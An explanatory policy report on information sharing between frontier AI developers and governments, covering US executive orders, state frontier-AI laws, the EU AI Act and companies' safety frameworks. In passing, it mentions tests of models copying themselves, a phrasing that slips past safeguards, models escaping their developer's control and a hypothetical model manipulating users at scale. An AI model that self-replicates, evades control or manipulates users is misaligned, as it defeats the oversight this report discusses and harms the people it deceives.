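# Information sharing between frontier AI developers and governments

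## Who holds information about frontier models and who asks for it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A model's developer, the company that trains and controls it, learns things about it that outsiders cannot easily find out. Governments want to know what the model can do, how well the developer secures it, who misuses it, and what has gone wrong. Since 2023 they have asked for this information through voluntary commitments, executive orders and statutes. Developers withhold some of it, sometimes only to protect themselves and sometimes for reasons a government ought to share, since a careless disclosure can help someone steal a model or expose users' private conversations.

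### What only the developer can see

Developers know more than governments about a frontier model even before it exists. A company plans how much computing power to use, which data to train on and what behaviour to reward, and it can carry out much of that plan without telling anyone. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, but policymakers often lack all of this information. The training data matter for safety as well as for copyright. Filtering them can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats, but an outsider who cannot see the data cannot check whether the developer filtered them.

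Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, drew up a fuller inventory. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so it is partly a view from the inside. It covers:

- current and upcoming training runs;
- safety tests before and after release, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm;
- safeguards, meaning the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests;
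- the developer's own security and staff screening;
- incidents, down to near misses.

The appendices list detailed requests for the physical locations of the data centres used for a training run, the known vulnerabilities in the software, and all the biology papers and laboratory protocols in the training data.

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a released model, and many people do, but they test it with its safeguards on and see only their own traffic. The developer can test the model before release, switch off its safeguards, and look across all its users' traffic for signs that someone is building malware.

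Internal use is even harder to observe, because a model that is never released may leave no traces outside the company. Developers increasingly rely on their most capable models for internal engineering and AI research, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out a circular problem for regulators. A regulator needs to know a system's training compute, capabilities and uses to establish that a law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. The paper's example is AIREA, a US bill that would let officials request code, training data and even the model itself from every covered developer, though they could hardly do so if they did not know the developer was covered.

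In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

### Weights, trade secrets and personal data

Developers guard a model's weights more closely than anything else. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Protecting the weights conflicts with disclosure because every extra machine that holds the file, and every document that describes its defences, gives a thief another way in.

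A trade secret, such as a new training method, is information that has commercial value because it is secret. The law protects it only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A developer that shares a trade secret with an agency without a promise of confidentiality risks losing both the secret and its legal protection.

Personal data are information about an identifiable person. Developers hold large amounts of them, including names, payment details and, above all, what users have typed. Disclosing evidence of misuse conflicts with privacy because the evidence is in those same conversations, and logs that identify one attacker can also expose many people who did nothing wrong.

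Developers have a reason not to disclose their training data, since rights holders could use a precise list as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that withholding this information can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. National security is the main reason governments ask developers for information, but it is also a reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon is useful to anyone who wants that weapon.

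### The parties and what they want

Kolt and colleagues give four reasons for a developer to withhold information: rivals may exploit what it discloses, its reputation may suffer, it may face legal liability, and it may be the first to disclose while its competitors stay silent. They also worry that a duty to hand over test results could deter a company from testing rigorously. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) base their advice to regulators partly on the assumption that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. That seems a fair starting point, but developers also have reasons to share information. A government may know about attackers the company has not noticed, and a respected outside test can reassure customers.

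The home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer is based, includes several parties that want information for different reasons. A regulator wants to write sensible rules and check that firms follow them. Security agencies want early warning so that they can repair weak systems before attackers get the same tools. Defence officials may want to use the model themselves, so a developer that reports to its home government may be informing a customer as well as a regulator. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department gave a mixture of these reasons for wanting reports from developers. It began with the need to make models available to defence manufacturers and to decide whether to stimulate model development, and it also cited accidents, cyberattacks and biological weapons.

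Testing institutes are state bodies that evaluate frontier models. The two most important here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's institute, CAISI. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to reports from November 2026, has since been renamed CAISSI. An institute needs access to the model more than it needs documents, because its value lies in running its own tests.

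Kolt and colleagues want any government recipient to have information security, technical competence, the capacity to act and independence. In late 2026, the US institute looked weak on the last two. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the institute money and standing. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer does not want a weak tester.

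Foreign governments have to deal with the same models but have less leverage over the developers. Their citizens use the models, and attackers can use the models against their hospitals and banks, but the developer's staff and computers are often in another country. Britain has the better-funded institute, UK AISI, but still depends on American companies for access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let UK AISI test its new models. It was the second time in a month for Anthropic.

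Other developers want to hear about attacks, because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. They would also like to know how their rivals train their models, so a developer has to warn them about an attack without revealing how it trains its own.

External auditors check a developer's claims and need enough information to contradict them. At a White House meeting on 3 December 2026, companies that had signed a voluntary accord on AI agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because the companies do the hiring, the auditors' independence is open to question.

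The last group is the public, which includes users, researchers, journalists, and people whom a model has harmed. They want to judge whether a product deserves trust and what laws to ask for. The Associated Press contrasts them with car buyers, who can see data from crash tests run by a US agency. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, but it covers only harms that deployed systems have already caused. It leaves out vulnerabilities and near misses, which often only the developer knows about.

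### From voluntary promises to a reporting duty, and back

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) contains company promises both to share information and to protect it. The companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. They also promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property and to limit access to employees who needed it for their jobs. For each significant new release, they would publish a report on what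 the model could and could not do. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered the same issues. The text specified no office, deadline or penalty for sharing with governments.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, turned part of this into a duty. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president demand information from industry for the sake of national defence. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company had to report:

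- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the weights, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, including tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Schuett and colleagues point out that the order was aimed at systems more advanced than any that existed when they wrote.

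Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. This duty applied to closely networked machines in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum. The duty partly solved the regulator's circular problem, because officials could learn who was able to train a frontier model before they knew that anyone had done so, although they could not learn what the model was like.

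On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, it proposed in the Federal Register to make the reports quarterly, each covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months, and it promised to keep them confidential. President Trump ended the reporting duty on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, by revoking his predecessor's executive order that had imposed it. The order was one of 78 actions he rescinded through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

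The same administration then turned back towards access with the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other selected organisations receive them. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called this a notable departure for an otherwise deregulatory administration, and attributed it to the prospect that criminals will soon have the tools that now help defenders find security flaws. Unlike the 2023 order, which required reports, the 2026 order seeks the model itself and lets developers refuse. Outsiders cannot easily judge the terms because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*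 (2026) in September.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

People arguing about these arrangements often conflate activities that work quite differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between them. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

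| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, usually before any particular event | After an event that meets set criteria, within a set time | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among developers, researchers and governments | Usually from a developer to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
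| Usual basis | Trust and mutual agreement | Law, regulation or an agreement | The developer's own teams and plans, with outside help |

Suppose a developer notices a new way of phrasing requests that gets past its safeguards. If it warns other developers and a security agency, it is sharing information. If someone then uses the method to break into a hospital's network, and the law requires developers to report such an event, the developer's notice to the authority is an incident report. Closing the attacker's account, fixing the safeguard and helping the hospital recover are incident response.

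The Forum thinks confusing these does practical harm. If something a company discloses in a sharing group can trigger a reporting duty, the company will disclose less. If a deadline assumes the company has already found the root cause, the authority will get premature and unreliable reports. An authority can also collect reports diligently and still have nobody able to act on them. This is plausible, but the Forum argues largely by analogy with other industries and gives no figures for frontier AI. Its members would also have to file the reports, so they may benefit from the narrow definitions it argues for. In slides for a workshop two days later, which NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published under the same title, the Forum rules out any role for itself in mandatory incident reporting.

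The Forum would generally leave the reporting of near misses to voluntary channels, so that serious reports are not lost among many minor ones. Kolt and colleagues say governments should receive information about near misses as well as incidents that caused real harm. Under the Forum's approach, an authority's early warnings depend on companies choosing to report their near misses.

The three-way scheme also has no obvious place for the reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. Developers would have owed them every quarter whether or not anything had gone wrong, so they were not incident reports. They were also compulsory and one-way, so they were not sharing in the Forum's sense. They are better called standing disclosures, meaning documents or reports that a developer owes on a schedule or on request. California and New York have since adopted standing disclosures in laws that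 call for quarterly confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*.

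## Deciding what to share with whom

A duty to report rarely settles what a developer's report should contain. The 2023 executive order called for "information, reports, or records" on training, but Kolt and colleagues point out that it did not specify their contents. Someone still has to decide how much detail to give the government, and decide separately for each other party that could use the same facts, such as a rival company or an institute abroad.

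### Four questions for each item

A developer can make most of these choices by asking four questions about each item and each possible recipient. The questions condense ideas from the published proposals and are not an established test.

1. Which decision would the recipient make with the information?
2. What harm would follow if it leaked?
3. Would a less revealing form do?
4. When does the recipient need it?

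Asking what decision the information would inform excludes material that an office would only file. For example, an agency that learns a model can help design a pathogen can ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders more strictly, but it could do nothing useful with the details of how the developer rewarded the model during training. Members of the public can still qualify as recipients, because deciding whether to trust a company is also a decision.

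The harm from a leak depends on who gets the information and whether anyone can undo the damage. A company can replace a leaked password, but it cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Harm to the public should also be considered separately from harm to the company's profits. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they manage risk, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) stresses that this wording calls for weighing the harm of disclosure against its benefit to society. Commercial sensitivity alone therefore does not justify withholding information.

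A developer can reveal less by sharing only a yes-or-no statement, a grade or a summary, or by letting officials read a full document only at its office. Belfield suggests that a company could tell the public whether its security meets its commitments, and tell its home government which of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND it has reached. Kolt and colleagues propose that a report on a safety incident describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

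Timing matters because some decisions take months to prepare. Testing institutes can set staff aside if they know when a training run will end. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether developers should disclose information by a set date, such as a fixed number of days before release, or when a model reaches a capability threshold. Regulators probably need both triggers, because a date is easier to enforce but a model can become dangerous long before release.

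A developer need not send information to a recipient who has no decision to make about it. If a leak would do serious harm and a less sensitive version would not be enough to support the decision, the developer should send the full version to the fewest people who can act on it.

### Where the published proposals differ

Kolt and colleagues sort information by subject. Government would receive everything, including the architecture, data and training objectives of current and planned models. Other developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks, harms and safeguards. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any, which gives companies a reason to join and prevents free-riding. Different agencies could receive different parts, so evidence of a dangerous capability need not go to all of them.

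Belfield sorts by time, and asks what a company could disclose before a training run begins. He lists eight items:

- when training will start and end;
- how much computing power it will use;
- what the training data contain;
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it may approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will watch for surprises during training;
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, what powers it and how large it is;
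- what protects the site, the staff and the software;
- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

He argues that companies already have to know all this, so writing it down would cost little compared with the training run. Officials could also check some of the answers against each other. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If the stated duration, computing power, dataset size and expected capability are inconsistent, officials have reason to ask more. This is an easy test of honesty because nobody has to see the model, although a company could in principle falsify all four figures consistently.

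A third approach, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, directs information to those who can act on it. Researchers proposed it for the United States in June 2024, borrowing from cybersecurity, where people who discover a software flaw privately warn those who can fix it before telling the public. They based their definition of a dual-use capability on the 2023 executive order and added that such capabilities may also be useful for defense. Anyone who found one, whether the developer, a contracted tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to defenders, meaning agencies, AI companies or other firms able to reduce the danger.

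Under the proposal for coordinated disclosure, government should not collect methods, whereas Kolt and colleagues would have developers describe their training techniques to officials. Whether officials need to know about methods depends on the decision they are making. An agency protecting power stations against a new kind of cyberattack needs to know what the model can do, not how the company trained it. A regulator deciding whether a developer filtered its data properly does need to know something about the method. Methods are also hard to distinguish from safeguards. Kolt and colleagues concede that a technique for making a model behave as intended is both part of its capability and a way of reducing risk, so they are unsure whether rivals should hear about it.

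The proposals also disagree about who should receive security details. Kolt and colleagues' appendix on cybersecurity would give other developers and outside experts the results of attempts to break into a company's systems, along with its encryption standards, its access controls and full reports of any stolen weights. Belfield would share such detail only with trusted recipients such as the home government. His position looks safer, because rivals seldom need to know how a company controls its doors and passwords, and each additional recipient is another place the information could be stolen from. He adds that private exchanges between competitors could raise problems under competition law, which a third party or a government process could reduce, but that disclosure to the public or a government should not raise them.

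Kolt and colleagues do not include the public among the direct recipients, and rely on independent experts in universities and civil society. Belfield is more open to public disclosure, but for five of his eight items he says only that someone must weigh the drawbacks against the benefits. He does not say who should do this, and a company would presumably give a lot of weight to the drawbacks for itself.

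Coordinated disclosure has a different weakness because it depends on people recognising what they should report. Many of the 66 experts its designers interviewed thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. With vague definitions, companies worried about penalties might send the coordinator many trivial reports, while those worried about losing legal protection might report too little.

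### Items and recipients

Cells in plain type follow a source. Cells in italics are judgements based on the four questions.

| Item | Public | Regulator | Security agencies | Other developers | Auditors | Foreign institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | *Rough dates, expected risk level* | Full plan | Dates, sites, computing power | Nothing | *Full plan, on site* | *Date when testing could begin* |
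| Capability results | *Conclusions* | Full results | Full results in their own field | Risk results, no training methods | *Full results and test records* | *Conclusions and how testers reached them* |
| Safeguards | *What they cover, how well they held up* | Detailed explanation | Detailed explanation | Explanation of techniques | *Everything, with a right to test* | *Summary, more detail if testing* |
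| Security measures | Statement that they suffice | Security level and measures | Measures and known weaknesses | Only what is necessary, through a third party | *Everything, on site* | *Security level* |
| Internal deployment | *Main uses* | Confidential risk summaries | *Dangerous capabilities in use* | *Nothing routine* | *Usage records, on site* | *Risks that could cross borders* |
| Incidents | *Summary after repair* | Full report | Full report | Anonymous account, no training details | *Full report and response* | *Prompt warning if exposed* |
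| User-level threat data | Reports on disrupted misuse | *Totals* | *Identities only for a specific threat, with legal authority* | *Attack patterns, no identities* | *Samples without identities* | *Attack patterns, no identities* |
| Training-data provenance | *Kinds of source* | Lists of datasets | Lists of biological data | Decisions to exclude dangerous biology | *Full lists, on site* | *What the developer filtered out* |
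| Weights | *Nothing* | *Testing access, no copy* | *Testing access, no copy* | *Nothing* | *Testing access, no copy* | *Testing access, no copy* |

Of the 54 cells, 21 follow a source and 33 are judgements. Most of the sourced cells come from Kolt and colleagues, who write about "government actors" in general, so their advice fills the regulators' column and most of the security agencies' column. Belfield is the source for security measures in the columns for the public and other developers, and for dates, sites and computing power in the security agencies' column. The regulators' cell on internal deployment is based on the summaries that California and New York call for. The public's cell on threat data is based on the reports that OpenAI already issues. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, counts these reports in OpenAI's favour.

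Every entry in the auditors' column is a judgement. Auditors see nearly everything the company's managers saw, but mostly at the developer's premises, so they have no copy to lose. The independent experts in Kolt and colleagues' scheme are not a good model for auditors, because they mainly advise government and receive only what other developers receive.

Every entry in the column for foreign institutes is also a judgement. These institutes decide whether to test a model and whether to warn organisations in their own countries. Conclusions and timely warnings help with both decisions, but information about training methods doesn't help with either.

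A developer could reasonably share more security information with other developers than the table allows, especially after an attack that might hit them next. The row on weights also has an exception, since some developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

### A biological threshold crossed during training

A hypothetical developer is halfway through a training run when its staff test a checkpoint, a saved copy of the unfinished model. They find that it can guide someone with little laboratory experience through most of the steps of producing a dangerous virus. The company's own policy treats this ability as a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Nobody outside the company has used the model, so there are no user data to consider. There is also no incident to report, unless someone has stolen the weights or already misused the model.

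Security agencies should hear first, within a day or so, because they can immediately run their own tests, help protect the company against theft and contact the DNA manufacturers. The regulator needs the same notice and the training plan, since the planned end date shows how long the regulator has before a finished and probably more capable model exists. Tests on an unfinished model can mislead, so the first notice can be a single page marked as provisional. Full results can follow once the developer has repeated the tests.

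Results from tests of a model's biological capabilities are the hardest to share safely. In their appendix on biology, Kolt and colleagues ask developers to disclose whether a model can explain how to acquire or make a controlled pathogen, whether it can carry out the whole process, and how much it adds to what people could do without AI. A transcript that fully answers these questions may come close to being usable instructions for making a pathogen. Officials deciding whether to tighten DNA screening can instead use a summary of which steps the model helps with and by how much. The few specialists who must judge whether the instructions would work can read the transcripts at the developer's office.

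Other developers have to decide whether to run similar tests and whether to remove similar material from their own training data. To do so, they need to know the kind of task and the outcome, but not the exact prompts. The appendix gives conflicting guidance. It reserves evaluations of laboratory know-how and genetic sequence design for government, yet it would also send the results of biological-risk tests to other developers and experts, and one test can easily fall under both headings. Leaving out the company's name may do little to hide its identity, because so few companies train such models that readers could guess. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluations themselves can also reveal the developer.

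The decision is harder for the list of biology papers in the training data. An agency trying to tighten DNA screening has no use for it, but a regulator might need it to find out whether the company's filtering failed. An inspector could examine the list on site without taking a copy.

Crossing the threshold also makes the weights more attractive to thieves. The security agencies therefore need to know about the company's defences and their weaknesses straight away, but a public announcement should wait until the company has strengthened its defences. That wait needs a limit, so the regulator could set a date by which the company must announce that a model crossed the threshold and how it responded. A rule tied to the model's release could keep the public uninformed for good, because the company may decide to use the model only internally.

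If the developer plans to offer the model in a foreign institute's country, that institute should receive the conclusion earlier and in confidence. An auditor can later check when staff saw the result, who decided to continue training and whether the notices went out on time. The developer keeps the weights where they are throughout, and any outside testing runs on machines it controls.

### What developers promise

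The commitments in companies' published safety frameworks are the best available evidence of whether a real company would send those first notices. These frameworks are policies on how companies will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, most of them about matters other than disclosure. Phrases such as "we may consider" lowered a company's score. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

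The most relevant criterion covers sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less, including OpenAI at 10%. Anthropic had promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed protections above the second level of its safety scale, and to share information about biological and other weapons-related capabilities of concern with organisations such as testing institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI mentioned working with government and industry bodies but didn't specify what it would tell them.

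Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI much higher on publishing its risk assessments, giving it 75%, the same as Anthropic. So a company can promise the public a good deal of openness while promising officials very little early warning. For the imaginary developer above, a report published at release would come months too late.

These scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework, so G42's high score is less independent than the others. They also assessed what companies wrote rather than what they did. A company could brief officials every week without having promised to, and another could break a firm promise. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised. xAI also changed its February 2025 promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases to "may notify" by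 August.

For a December 2025 report, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, searched for companies' commitments to tell a government when a model crosses a danger threshold. It found one from Anthropic and a weaker one from Google DeepMind, which said it would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model posed a serious risk that the company had not dealt with. It found none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five.

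The Chinese companies in the same edition differ because Chinese rules already require them to report illegal content and users' misuse to the authorities, though those rules concern unlawful content more than catastrophic risk. One of them, Z.ai, also told the institute in a survey that it had a 24-hour communication protocol and named contacts with government agencies for particular risks, such as biological ones. That is more specific than anything the American companies had promised, but it is Z.ai's own account.

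In the July 2026 edition, which uses evidence up to 3 June, Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+, and the other five companies a D or D-. We can learn little from these grades about warnings to government, because seven reviewers graded whole subject areas using their own weightings, and information sharing combined ten indicators, including whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models and whether it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The recommendations are more informative. The institute advised OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which implies that it had still found no such commitment.

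Anthropic's lead may also have shrunk, because the 90% score and the December 2025 finding are both based on a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version turned binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The institute's examples concern pausing development, so they do not show whether Anthropic kept its promise to notify the government in the new version. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the July edition that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

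### Wide disclosure or need-to-know

Under a need-to-know rule, information goes only to people who need it for a particular task. The main argument for the rule is that nobody can take a disclosure back. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, attackers can learn from a public report what to look for while the hospitals are still vulnerable, whereas a private warning lets defenders start on fixes first. Secrecy also makes it easier for a company to be frank about its weaknesses, because its rivals and the press won't see the document.

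Wide disclosure also protects against a recipient that does nothing. If one understaffed office holds all the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether it has read them. Public statements also let people compare what a company promised with what it did. Belfield gives the example of a developer that announces before training which outside bodies will test its model and how many weeks they will have. Anyone can check the announcement when the model comes out, and a company that gave its testers less time than it had promised would have to explain why. Stelling and colleagues could compare companies' frameworks only because the companies had published them. They found that a company that adopted its peers' best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

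External evaluators cannot fully make up for a lack of public disclosure, because companies may control what the evaluators publish. None of the twelve frameworks contained a promise to let evaluators write and publish their findings without interference.

The choice depends largely on whether secrecy still gains any time. The designers of coordinated disclosure argue that an early warning helps only while hostile actors either do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. Once a comparable model is freely available, keeping the finding secret mainly protects the developer. This usually happens eventually, because the cost of training a model of a given ability falls over time. Some facts are hard to keep secret from the start. Belfield notes that satellite images can often show how a data centre gets its power, and that a cluster drawing a gigawatt is so large that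 observers could guess its purpose.

Companies and officials can agree with all of this and still disagree about a particular document, and the evidence will not settle their disagreement. Kolt et al. and Belfield argue mostly from principle and examples in other industries. They do not count how often disclosures about frontier models have helped an attacker or changed an official's decision.

Judging by the arguments alone, companies should publish their conclusions and procedures by default, including which thresholds a model crossed, who tested it and for how long. They should share working instructions, unfixed weaknesses and users' identities only with those who need to know them. A developer that wants to withhold anything else on safety grounds should have to give a reason and an end date for the restriction. Someone other than the developer should be able to reject the reason, since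 a company with an embarrassing test result will be tempted to call it dangerous.

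## Standing disclosures to regulators and auditors

If a developer redacts a document that California, New York or Illinois law requires it to publish, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years. None of the three laws sets an end date for a redaction or expressly lets an official overrule one. Most standing disclosures are similarly weak because the laws define the documents fairly well but give recipients few ways to test the contents.

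### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first state frontier AI safety law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois then enacted SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) counts as the third state law on the same template.

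Each law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in the 2023 executive order, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company owes:

- a frontier AI framework on its website, explaining how it sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally;
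- a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played;
- a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Instead of publishing a separate transparency report, a company can put the same information in the system card, the technical description that many developers already publish with a new model.

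These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A company that found its model manipulating users on a large scale could therefore have no duty to report it under any of the three laws.

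The quarterly summaries have a gap too, since a company has to summarise only the assessments it has made. But its framework must describe how it assesses internal use, and it must comply with that framework, so it would break the law if it had promised assessments and skipped them. California lets a developer specify a different reasonable schedule by writing to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to the change.

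Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical. The wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, so a careful company would write its framework to meet New York's standard.

New York also requires a disclosure statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes. The statement lists the company's addresses, three contacts and its main owners (for a private company, everyone with a stake of 5% or more). It reveals almost nothing about the models, but the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone can see which have not. Large developers each pay a share of the office's costs. The office can add reporting duties by regulation, for example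 by requiring companies to send it their frameworks.

Illinois requires a similar disclosure statement each year from 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. These dates come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that one chamber passed to the other, so the signed Act may differ in its details. Lawyers may also disagree about when the transparency reports start. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives 2028 as the start date, but the engrossed text sets no separate date for them, which suggests 2027. This hardly matters in practice because California and New York will require the same report in 2027.

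A large developer can incur a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report and may not make false statements, but the penalty clauses name only large developers.

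### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold that doesn't depend on revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can find out about a model before its release.

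Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, give usable information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattack. Publishing the weights under an open licence does not exempt a provider from these extra duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duties began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for older models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

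Under the Act, developers hand over technical documentation only when a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, asks for it. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way of showing compliance, and Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among its signatories. Signatories to its safety and security chapter send the AI Office two documents without waiting for a request. They send their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a Model Report, which sets out a model's risks and safeguards, by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office receives both without redactions, apart from any in the Model Report that national security law requires, while the public may get only summaries. In the American states, by contrast, officials get the same redacted frameworks and transparency reports as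 the public.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one part of these frameworks, the allocation of responsibility for systemic risk. A signatory must set out who at the company oversees the risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the work is sound. An investigator can use this information to identify whom to interview.

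Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Act caps fines for model providers at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

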